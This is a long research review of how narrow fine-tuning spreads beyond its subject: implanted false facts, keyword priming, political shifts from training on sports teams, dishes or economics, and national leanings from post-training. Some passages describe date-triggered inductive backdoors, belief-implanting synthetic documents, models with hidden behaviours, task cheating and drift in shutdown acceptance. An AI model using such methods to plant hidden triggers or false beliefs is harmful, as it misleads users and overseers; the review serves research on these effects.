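Subtracting the original model's answers would remove facts that were already true, but not drift, because narrow training can damage Qwen3-14B in ways unrelated to its subject. *your model organisms might be fried* gives an example from AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. After one model was trained to defer to users, its rate of correctly using its reasoning format fell from 100 to 56 per cent. One of the people who built those models attributes this to a new chat format without reasoning, which may not apply to cds-jb's adapters. The risk of drift is still a reason to use a control from unrelated training,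 and the collection contains thousands of them. Testers could put the Finnish IKEA questions to the octopus model, which had the same kind of training on another subject, and subtract its answers instead of the original model's.

Each card reports results for one adapter on one base model. A second adapter trained on a fresh set of 48 documents might well have a different reach, and we can't tell from the cards how different it would be.

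### How many documents a firmly held false claim takes

cds-jb's forty-eight documents are very few compared with other work on implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to answer in line with a false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The lower figure is about forty times the number cds-jb used.

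Both results can be right. Slocum and colleagues also trained on fewer different documents for the same number of steps, so the model saw each one more often. For plausible claims, a much smaller set worked about as well. For one blatantly false claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered agreement on open questions from 80 to 50 per cent. The cards don't list how many passes cds-jb made over the 48 documents, but many passes could have produced a strong preference for the trained answer. It is also easier to produce a preference on forced-choice questions than a claim the model will defend in an argument, and the cards report no test of whether the model would do so.

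A claim's plausibility before training strongly affected how firmly it took hold. Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims, ranging from invented recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, to contradictions of basic science. The probability the original model gave the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold (an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures). The model's 1-to-10 rating of the claim's plausibility was a much weaker predictor. Placing Monaco in Spain contradicts a fact any large model will have learned, so it is probably among the hardest claims to implant.

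Tests of the model's internal activity gave similar results. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classified most implanted claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers looked for any direction in the activity that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They found one for most claims, but not for the most plausible ones.

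The documents' credibility seemed to have little effect on what the model learned. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. A notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false, clearly weakened only the blatantly false claims. When asked directly, the model recognised such documents as false, but training on them still implanted the claim. This makes it less likely that spread to neighbours depends on a careful inference from the training texts.

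Implanted claims affected the model's reasoning well beyond the claims themselves. After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Claims taught only in English also appeared in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean answers about as often as in English ones. In tests on models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models adopted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

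The tests in *Believe It or Not* check whether a model accepts what a claim implies, while cds-jb's ladders check whether the claim spreads to similar entities. If Monaco were in Spain, its police would presumably be Spanish, but nothing would follow about Andorra. A model could therefore do well on the tests and still score low on a ladder, which would be the ideal result for anyone who wanted to teach it only that claim.

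When Slocum and colleagues trained only on the synthetic documents, as cds-jb did, they found a different kind of spread, in which the model brought up the claim where it did not belong. One set of documents asserted that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. When a user asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model offered Relyvrio and its trial results as an example. It could even work the drug into advice about a career in health policy. Because the model did not credit other drugs with Relyvrio's results, asking about a rival drug might have revealed no spillover, even though users would have read a good deal of unrequested praise for Relyvrio.

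*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a matching change inside such models. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. When they added the difference back to the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. The difference therefore carried information about the subject of the training, even though the random text was unrelated to it.

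Slocum and colleagues included ordinary web pages in their main training runs, which reduced the problem. They reduced it further by putting the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and not training the model to predict the tag. Many of the documents open with the false claim, so a model trained without the tag learns to bring up the claim at the start of any text. Adding the tag lets the model learn to do so only when the tag is present. Models trained this way still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did, but the false belief was about as strong as without the tag.

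cds-jb's adapters had neither the web pages nor, as far as the cards show, a tag. That may have increased their reach. On the other hand, Slocum and colleagues also found that fewer documents meant fewer stray mentions, and 48 is very few. It isn't clear which effect is larger. In an ordinary training run, one claim would be a small part of a varied mixture, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how far a claim would spread from there.

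### Why an unlikely answer leaks into other questions

The blanket use of "Africa" resembles what Sun and colleagues call priming, as when "vermilion" became an answer to all sorts of questions about colour. They studied it with 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The places were Guatemala, Tajikistan and Canada, so part of the experiment is close to teaching a model a false location. (Canada is also the trained answer of cds-jb's *baikal_canada*, which moves Lake Baikal there.)

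Each text had its own training run. The text took one of the eight places in a training batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row, while the model was otherwise learning from ordinary material. The researchers then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after unrelated openings $T$ on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}\right]$$

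Dividing by the earlier probability accounts for answers that were already likely, which the averages on cds-jb's cards do not. But a ratio can make a small change look large. A keyword whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 100, even though the model will still hardly ever use it.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Priming followed when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma models and Meta's Llama models. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when they were 20 batches apart.

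Sun and colleagues tested whether surprise was the cause by rewriting the 48 texts that produced the most priming. They added intermediate ideas that led up to the keyword and made it less unexpected. The median priming score fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Simply paraphrasing the texts, or adding sentences that stated their logical consequences, reduced priming less.

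The researchers also tested a second remedy, which needed no new text. They discarded the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes from training and kept the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96 per cent while leaving the memory of the text largely intact. Nobody knows quite why it works. One possible explanation for priming is that a surprising word takes larger weight changes to learn, and these also affect the model's responses to other prompts. In PaLM 2, learning and priming rose together over the first few training steps, as this would predict, but in Llama and Gemma they did not.

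Together with the results on plausibility, this suggests that an unlikely claim may be both hard to implant and prone to leak. Training would teach the model the claim only weakly, but would make the surprising word at its centre more likely everywhere. On cds-jb's scale, such a claim would have a modest near figure and a high far one. Italy is arguably the least likely home for a company so often described as Scandinavian, and Italian IKEA has the highest far figure of the three IKEA models. However, its near figure is also the highest, and the ladders differ too much for a fair comparison.

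The Nile models offer a better test because the collection includes both the Ethiopian model and *nile_source_india*, which has the same anchor but a far less plausible answer. If surprise causes the leak, "India" should gain more than "Ethiopia" on questions about distant rivers. A fair comparison would use the same rivers for both models, exclude any that rise in India or Ethiopia, and subtract the original model's results from each model's.

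## Training preferences for sports teams or national dishes and finding changed politics

A trained preference, unlike an edited fact, has no correct set of consequences. But people who share a taste often share politics too, so researchers can use this pattern to predict in which direction training will shift the model's politics and then test the prediction.

### Acting on what the training data only imply

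Such predictions assume that a model is capable of out-of-context generalization. The first clear experiments testing this are from 2023 and 2024. They used models that are now old and tested them on questions with right answers.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with different habits and trained GPT-3 and LLaMA models on descriptions of them. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, without mentioning Pangolin or German. A model passed if it replied in German. Models failed when the training data repeated each description in the same words. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and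 partly succeeded when it named only the company. Larger models did better.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) left out the descriptions. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the city as Paris, but together they do. The trained model often correctly answered questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed, so the trained model had probably worked out the city during training, not when asked. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and on more complex problems.

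The distances to City 50337 are enough to identify the city. A person's favourite sports teams may hint at where they live, but they are much weaker evidence of how that person votes.

### Two lists of favourite teams

Terry trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on such lists. One copy learned to name 98 teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and the other learned to name 99 teams from the South. Several teams could come from the same college, such as Clemson football, Clemson basketball and Clemson baseball.

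Terry fixed nine questions in advance. Eight measured the model's support, from 0 to 9, for gay marriage, abortion, immigration, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, the right to bear arms, welfare spending and each of the two main parties. The ninth measured how big a problem the model considered climate change. He predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

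Both models changed, but mostly in the same way. For eight of the nine questions, the original model put over 95 per cent of its probability on a single digit. Both trained models spread their probability more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. Both sometimes answered 1 for support for gay marriage, where the original almost always answered 9, and often answered 0 for support for ICE, where the original answered 5. Both also gave higher support ratings to the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one.

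A simple way to read this result is to split each model's shift on a question into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{coastal}} = d + a_{\text{coastal}} \qquad \Delta_{\text{Southern}} = d + a_{\text{Southern}}$$

Here $d$ is the shift that training on any list of favourite teams would cause, and $a$ is the shift that the region adds. Terry's prediction implies that the two $a$ terms have opposite signs. If so, the models should differ clearly, however large $d$ is, because $d$ cancels when one model's shift is subtracted from the other's. On most questions the models hardly differed, so most of the change was $d$.

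The study is therefore good evidence that training on sports can change answers about politics, and evidence against the simple theory that a model picks up whatever politics people associate with the trained entities. It is weaker evidence of spillover as defined here, which excludes drift, because Terry did not train a third copy on something neutral, such as favourite colours. Without that comparison, $d$ could come from sports, from stating preferences or from fine-tuning of any kind.

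Terry suggests two explanations. The original model usually says that as an AI it has no personal opinions, and the training may have taught it to have some, or it may have damaged the model. He gave the models their own more extreme ratings and asked for reasons, 50 times for each rating. In some replies, the trained models defended the number. In others, they took it back ("My response should have been a 9"), contradicted it or made no sense. For example, one explanation of a 9 for abortion was about taco ingredients. The original model almost always gave a clear justification for its own ratings.

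The experiment may also have tested the association theory poorly. South Carolina and Florida are both Southern and coastal, so if the coastal list included their teams, the two lists overlapped. Each list also gives about a hundred different favourite teams in answer to the same question, which hardly any real fan would do. With only one training run per list, the small differences between the models could be due to chance.

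Failed predictions are not unusual in this area. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that a dataset would bring out. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Israeli dishes and former German cities

Training on national dishes did shift a model's politics in the expected direction. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, which also reported the result on old bird names, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to name Israeli dishes when the prompt gave a date in 2027 and dishes from other countries when the date was earlier. When they then asked it political questions with a 2027 date in the prompt, its answers had a pro-Israel slant.

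The date gives this experiment a control that Terry's lacked. The same weights produce the answers for 2027 and for earlier years, so if training had only made the model more opinionated or less coherent, the change should appear at every date. A slant that is stronger for 2027 must be related to the Israeli dishes.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable subject. Training had strengthened features for Israel and Judaism in general, not only for food.

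Another experiment used the German names of cities that once belonged to Germany and are now in Poland or the Czech Republic, such as Breslau (now Wrocław). After learning to use these names, the model answered unrelated questions as if it were in Germany between the 1910s and the 1940s. A stronger association with Germany could explain why it talked about Germany, but not why it chose that period. The names are only weak evidence of the period, since many Germans still say "Breslau" today.

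Training on dishes changed the models' politics and training on teams did not, perhaps because every Israeli dish is associated with the same country, while the teams are associated with dozens of cities and only through them with a region. The dishes from other countries may also have helped. They make nationality the only thing that changes with the date, so the model has to represent "Israeli" to get the training answers right, whereas Terry's models could do well by memorising names.

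### Economics, music and workplace advice

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) is the most thorough study of political change after harmless-looking training. Its design is close to Terry's, with matched datasets that lean opposite ways, but its training data concern subjects instead of single entities. The researchers wrote 200 questions on economics and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view, in dry academic prose. For the right-leaning answers, they told the model not to mention parties or politicians or use partisan vocabulary. They then trained separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

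To measure the effect, Graham and colleagues asked the models about subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more left-wing answers. The shift is the average score after training minus the average before. The researchers also tested smaller datasets modelled on commercial uses. One pair contained business and finance advice, and another set contained workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant who favours structural explanations of individual problems.

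| Training data | Examples | Mean shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.152 |

The two economics models moved almost equally far in opposite directions. Their average shift is −0.009 and half the gap between them is 0.177, so on this measure nearly all the change depends on which way the data leaned. Terry expected this pattern but did not find it. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

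Training on musical taste had a similar effect. Graham and colleagues answered 100 conversational questions about music in two ways, one preferring country music and the other preferring pop, indie and hip-hop. Neither set of answers mentions policy or politicians, but the models trained on them still came to differ on politics. This study is the closest comparison to the one on sports teams, because both train a cultural taste that Americans associate with region and politics. But the music data consist of recommendations and personal memories, which reveal much more about a speaker than a team name does.

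Three other judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the answers almost identically (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), and forced-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to the economics sets removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward shift, which remained significant in only two of ten subject areas.

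Other shifts were smaller. On OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, training moved the original model's partisan score only from +0.05 to +0.01 with the right-leaning data and to +0.07 with the left-leaning data. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, shifted by −0.04 with the right-leaning data and +0.09 with the left-leaning data, much less than GPT-4.1. The model trained on balanced economics also ended up to the right of the original. Either the balanced answers still leaned right compared with GPT-4.1, or training on economics of any kind moves the model to the right. Using the balanced model as the baseline would make the effect of the right-leaning data smaller and that of the left-leaning data larger.

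Leading questions produced a pattern more like Terry's. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts probing hard-right views and 85 probing hard-left views, and a judge scored how extreme the answers were. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. After right-leaning training the scores were 0.28 and 0.31, and after left-leaning training they were 0.17 and 0.37. Both models became more extreme on both sets, so the training made them less restrained in general as well as giving them a political lean.

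### A speaker who would say such things

One explanation is that training changes what the model takes its own character to be. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the fact that pre-training teaches a model to continue texts by all sorts of people, which requires some representation of their opinions and manners. Post-training then settles on one character, the helpful assistant. Further training on an answer to a prompt makes that character more like the sort of person who would give that answer, including in ways the training data does not cover.

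The idea resembles updating on evidence. For two possible characters A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Suppose a conservative character is only 1.1 times as likely as a progressive one to choose country music in any one answer. A hundred such answers, if independent, would multiply the odds that the speaker is conservative rather than progressive by $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, and answers from one speaker are not independent. Still, the example shows how many answers could together be strong evidence of a political identity even when each is weak evidence alone.

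The German city names fit this account well, since a speaker who uses them might be living in the Germany of that time. It also fits the best-known result of this kind, in which training on insecure code makes a model give hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Some exceptions in Graham and colleagues' data make sense on this account too. A model trained to prefer classical music in the voice of a snobbish professor moved to the political right on some subjects but to the left on the environment, as a real professor might.

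The strongest support comes from an experiment in which Graham and colleagues wrote 100 accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the style of a wellness magazine without changing the content. The model trained on the rewritten answers became more credulous about health, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the one trained on the plain answers became slightly less credulous. The model trained on the rewritten answers also pushed back less against dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 for the original model. Some of the 0.48 increase may come from style, because answers to the control questions also shifted by 0.27, and a judge could mistake a wellness tone for credulity. The weaker pushback is harder to explain by style.

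Voice also affected the political shifts, which became smaller when the researchers rewrote the economics and music answers in a chatbot's usual tone without changing their content. The model inferring who is speaking would explain this, because an answer in the assistant's normal voice is weaker evidence that somebody else is talking.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) seems at first to show the opposite. The researchers trained a behaviour under a prompt that gives the model a role, such as "Competitor", and measured how far the behaviour stayed confined to that role. They first trained some copies, under the same prompt, to write as the model normally would on 8,000 web texts. When they then trained the behaviour into these copies, it spread more widely in all nine conditions. For cheating on tasks in the Competitor role, the confinement measure fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

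Spread increases in one study when the role is closer to the normal assistant, but decreases in the other when the tone is closer to it. These results may be compatible, because *The Persona Hierarchy Model* keeps the trained behaviour the same and changes whose behaviour it appears to be, while Graham and colleagues change how much the answers reveal about a speaker. A developer's training data could differ in both respects at once, so the net effect is hard to guess.

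Terry's result is hard to explain with the inferred-speaker account. If a hundred country-music answers can imply a conservative speaker, ninety-nine Southern teams should too. Perhaps liking Southern teams is weak evidence of someone's politics once the model accounts for liberal cities such as Austin and Atlanta, or perhaps no plausible speaker has that many favourite teams. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact, and an account that fits either outcome is of limited use in predicting the effect of the next dataset. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how complete their model is.

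### A wider category

The other possibility is that training on one part of a category strengthens the whole category, without a speaker being involved. Naming Israeli dishes requires the model to produce "Israeli" things. If it represents the country's food, politics and religion close together, training on the food may strengthen the politics too. The general features for Israel and Judaism fit this explanation directly.

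Training on food preferences may be an especially effective way to change how a model treats a country. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) searched a model for features that distinguish countries and repeatedly found ones for food, including separate features for French, Indian and Mexican cuisine. One feature, for Mediterranean olive oil, responded to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Training on dishes that activate that feature might well affect the model's treatment of all four countries, although the researchers did not test this.

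Political opinions also behave like a category. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans, such as supporters of the two main parties, give different majority answers. They trained three base models on one part of the questions and tested them on the rest, varying the share of training answers that came from each group. The test was a model's agreement with the first group:

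$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the answers that match each group's majority. On questions covered by the training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On the others, agreement moved in the same direction, but less, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the answers.

This shows that a political attitude reaches questions the training left out, but we would expect the same result whether the model learned a category of "Democratic opinions" or inferred a Democratic speaker. One result from Graham and colleagues favours plain association. They asked their models which way to turn at a fork in the road, whether to stir clockwise, and similar questions. The original model chose the option linked with "right" 47 per cent of the time, compared with 54 or 55 per cent for the right-trained models and 39 to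 42 per cent for the left-trained ones. Choices between east and west did not change. A person's politics shouldn't affect which way they stir, so the effect looks more like "vermilion" turning up in questions about sand, with the two senses of "right" linked somewhere in the model.

Prompting gives mixed evidence. When Graham and colleagues put five right-leaning economics answers in the original model's prompt, its answers on economics shifted nearly as far as after training, but its answers on most other subjects shifted much less. If the model only needed to recognise the speaker, five examples might have been enough to shift those answers as far as training did. But training supplied forty times as many answers and changed the weights, and the prompted model kept all its earlier safety training.

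Training on someone else's preferences would separate the two explanations better. The training examples could ask for a fictional character's favourite dishes, with the model answering for the character. The model's own politics should then change little if the effect comes from inferring a speaker, but should still change if it comes from strengthening a category.

### The effect of any training at all

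A third explanation is that fine-tuning on any subject can unsettle a model's political answers. Developers work hard to make models cautious about politics, and that caution may be easy to disturb. The main evidence comes from *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). They trained four small open models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and gave the resulting models a 62-question test that places people on a social and an economic scale.

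Neutral training data changed the scores about as often as political data did. Across the four models, four types of task and two scales, neutral data produced a statistically significant change in 26 of 32 cases and political data in 24. In Terry's terms, $d$ alone can be large, and his two models could have changed just as much after training on recipes or film reviews.

General disturbance does not explain the results on economics and music, because it cannot produce opposite shifts from two datasets that ask the same questions in the same format. Graham and colleagues' left- and right-trained models moved apart. Kamal and colleagues' measure would count both models as changed without showing this difference, because it records whether a score moved but not in which direction. They also chose their political datasets for their content, not for leaning in one direction.

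Work outside politics also suggests that content matters. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two open models on medical advice that was either correct or subtly harmful. He tested whether they would seek extra resources for themselves, accept being shut down and refuse harmful requests. The harmful advice caused a far larger shift than the correct advice. Kaplan also measured how much apparent change was noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. Terry's study has no comparable check, although he removes one source of noise by using probabilities instead of sampled answers.

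The same experiments suggest that reasoning can hide such changes in a current model. With reasoning on, Kaplan's Qwen3.5-9B gave much the same answers whether its training data were three-quarters harmful or contained only correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift that grew steadily with the share of harmful data. Liu and colleagues found a milder effect for political opinions, where reasoning reduced the exaggeration but left the learned preference in place. Terry asked for a single digit with no explanation, and Graham and colleagues used models that do not reason before answering, so both studies may show more political change than users of a reasoning model would see.

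## How post-training shifts a model's leaning toward its developer's country and toward others

Most of the models discussed so far are experiments, and the researchers who trained them know exactly what the training data contained. Companies that release models to the public rarely disclose their training data. But some publish two versions of a model, a *base model*, which has had only pre-training, and a *chat model*, which has also had post-training. Anyone can ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

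Bladon and Bent did this for seven pairs of models, using their questions about which of two countries acted more justifiably. The Western models are Mistral 7B (France), Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B (both United States). The Chinese models are Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu's GLM 4 9B. The questions cover all 28 pairings of eight countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela.

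### How far seven models moved on China

A model's score for China is its average log-odds of choosing China over the other country. A log-odds score $L$ corresponds to a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

Qwen's base model scored −0.15 and its chat model +2.91, so a typical probability of choosing China rose from 46 to 95 per cent. The odds grew about 21-fold, from 0.86 to 18. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the chat model's odds, not the increase over the base model.

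| Chinese model | Base | Chat | Shift | As probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 | 46% to 95% |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 | 19% to 48% |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 | 44% to 54% |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 | 38% to 33% |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Their chat versions ended at about 28 per cent for Llama, 27 for Gemma and 6 for Mistral. Mistral's figure is unreliable because its two answer letters had a combined probability of only 0.09.

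Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with the developer's country or region, with Yi as the exception. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. For Western developers, moving toward "home" only means moving away from China. In English, Mistral's chat model scores −1.46 on France, so its answers usually go against its developer's own country. The American models' preference against China is weakest when the other country is the United States, and loyalty to the United States would not produce that pattern.

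Another explanation for the Western shifts is that post-training made the models more decisive. All the base models already leaned slightly against China, so amplifying that lean would move every Western model toward its developer's country without any preference for that country. This would also explain Yi's result, but not Qwen's, which went from leaning against China to favouring it. Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan's final score is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GLM's shift took it to roughly neutral. GLM's base model is also unusual and may already have been trained on some post-training data.

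The scores also depend on whether the model gives its reasoning before answering. When Bladon and Bent asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, equivalent to 70 per cent. GLM's fell from −0.10, which looked neutral, to −2.47, a strong lean against China equivalent to 8 per cent. An instruction to be neutral reduced Qwen's score in immediate answers from +3.09 to +1.37.

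### How the prompt's language changes the score

Translating the questions into Chinese raised the score for China in five of the seven chat models, with the largest rise, 2.64, in Mistral. But the base models also became more favourable to China in Chinese, and across the seven pairs the chat models' extra gain was too small and irregular to distinguish from chance. Qwen's score fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese, and was +0.89 in French. Bladon and Bent suggest that its preference was already saturated, which would explain why the score did not rise but not why it fell.

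Switching from English to French had its clearest effect on Mistral, whose score for France rose from −1.46 to +0.45, or from 19 to 61 per cent. The two answer letters were about six times as probable in French as in English, so part of the rise may come from better measurement. The paper's text describes Mistral in French as the only chat model with a positive score for France, but its table lists five more.

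Larger and newer models respond more consistently to prompts in Chinese. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored answers from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-American), and reversed each proposition to cancel out the habit of agreeing. All 11 models moved toward China in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average, compared with 0.12 in Portuguese. The developer's country mattered about as much as the language. All five Chinese models leaned toward China, averaging −0.75, while the five American ones ranged from −0.28 to +0.52. The gap was widest on Taiwan, which Bladon and Bent deliberately left out, along with Xinjiang and Hong Kong. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used writing tasks on 60 political issues and found that the prompt's language changed four models' stances slightly more than the developer's country did.

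### Which other countries moved

Post-training also changed how the models treated countries other than the developer's own. Leaving out GLM, the spread between the eight countries' scores was 2.4 to 8.9 percentage points in the base models and 7.7 to 33.6 in the chat models. Qwen's grew from 3.9 to 30.3. Bladon and Bent show the shift for each country only in a chart, but they do give some chat models' preference for China over each opponent:

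| China against | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +4.39 | +0.28 |
| United States | +4.34 | +1.43 |
| France | +4.24 | −1.55 |
| Australia | +3.99 | −0.15 |
| Canada | +2.79 | −1.80 |
| Venezuela | +1.11 | −0.81 |
| Indonesia | +0.78 | −1.46 |

These scores describe the models after post-training, not how much they changed. But Qwen's base model treated the eight countries much alike, so most of the differences in its column probably arose in post-training. Japan does worse against China than Indonesia does, by 3.61 in log-odds. A general preference for China would raise all seven figures equally, so the model's treatment of at least one of those two countries must have changed as well.

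Alliance with the United States explains Qwen's column better than region or culture does. The five countries at the top are the United States and its allies, and Japan fares worst even though it is China's neighbour. But those five are also the richest of the seven, and the only others are Venezuela and Indonesia, so these data cannot separate alliance from wealth. A better test would add a poorer American ally, such as the Philippines, and a rich country outside the alliance, such as Singapore.

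The other Chinese models do not share Qwen's pattern. Baichuan favours China only against Venezuela and Indonesia, the two countries against which Qwen's preference is weakest. Yi favours China only against the United States and, barely, Japan. General drift could produce a different pattern of country preferences in each model, and seven models with undisclosed training are too few to rule out that explanation.

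Even Qwen's pattern may not be spillover, because Alibaba's post-training data could have included unflattering material about Japan. The best evidence that a leaning spreads comes from eight country names that Bladon and Bent invented, so no training text can have described these countries. Qwen's chat model favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most (+0.88) and the English-sounding Bretherland least (−1.03), while Mistral favoured Bretherland most and rated Zhaodong well below neutral. A name's sound was apparently enough to trigger the leaning. However, each culture had only one name, and Zhaodong is a real city in north-east China, so the models may already have had associations with it.

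### Evidence on allies from other studies

Studies of finished chat models find some grouping by alliance, but they cannot show when it arose. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes hypothetical conflicts, swaps the two countries' roles and checks which country the model treats better. Where the answers showed a clear lean, they favoured Iran over Israel in 11 per cent of cases, North Korea over South Korea in 11 per cent, Russia over Ukraine in 14 per cent and China over the United States in 24 per cent. The country favoured more often in each pair is the United States or a country it supports. The samples are small, with 19 to 38 cases per pair.

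*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) used stronger controls. It tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Swapping two neutral countries changed refusals no more than chance would. Models refused more often when either the user or the person affected was from China or one of its allies. This is consistent with models grouping countries by alliance, although the result pools China with its allies.

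American and Chinese models were both more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take it from others, so the direction of the bias did not depend on who built the model. If the bias came mainly from a preference for the developer's country, the two groups should have differed.

A third pattern depends on the prompt's language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, put the same political questions to commercial models in English and Chinese. The Chinese answers were more favourable to China, and several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear difference. Waight and colleagues call the effect on Russia and North Korea spillover. But Chinese-language texts about those countries are probably also friendlier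 than English ones, so the models could have learned each attitude directly.

The language effect on China persists in 2026 models. *Model Audit* reports it on the project's website for all nine systems tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The effect was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro because that model's English answers about China were already strongly favourable.

### What comparing training stages can show

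If a leaning is absent from the base model but present in the chat model, something in post-training made it appear in the answers. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may have created the preference or may have made the model express one that the forced-choice questions could not detect before.

The second possibility should be taken seriously because another method does detect national leanings in base models. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) wrote sentences whose wording determines the right label, such as one about a country that cannot support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. They swapped the country's name and measured how the labels changed. Across 16 models, Scandinavian countries got the most favourable labels, while North Korea, Syria and Russia were among those with the least favourable.

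Base models showed the same pattern as chat models. Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that post-training weakens the leanings, although one passage in their paper says they are weaker in the base models. Prompting in Chinese did not improve how the models treated China. Labelling a sentence is a different task from assigning blame, so this study and Bladon and Bent's could both be right about what they measured. But a "near neutral" result on Bladon and Bent's questions clearly does not mean that a base model treats all countries alike.

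Pre-training can also create a leaning that survives post-training. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B extra pre-training on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. General Chinese web text had a smaller effect. Because the researchers varied only the data, they could identify which data caused the change, which is not possible when comparing two released models.

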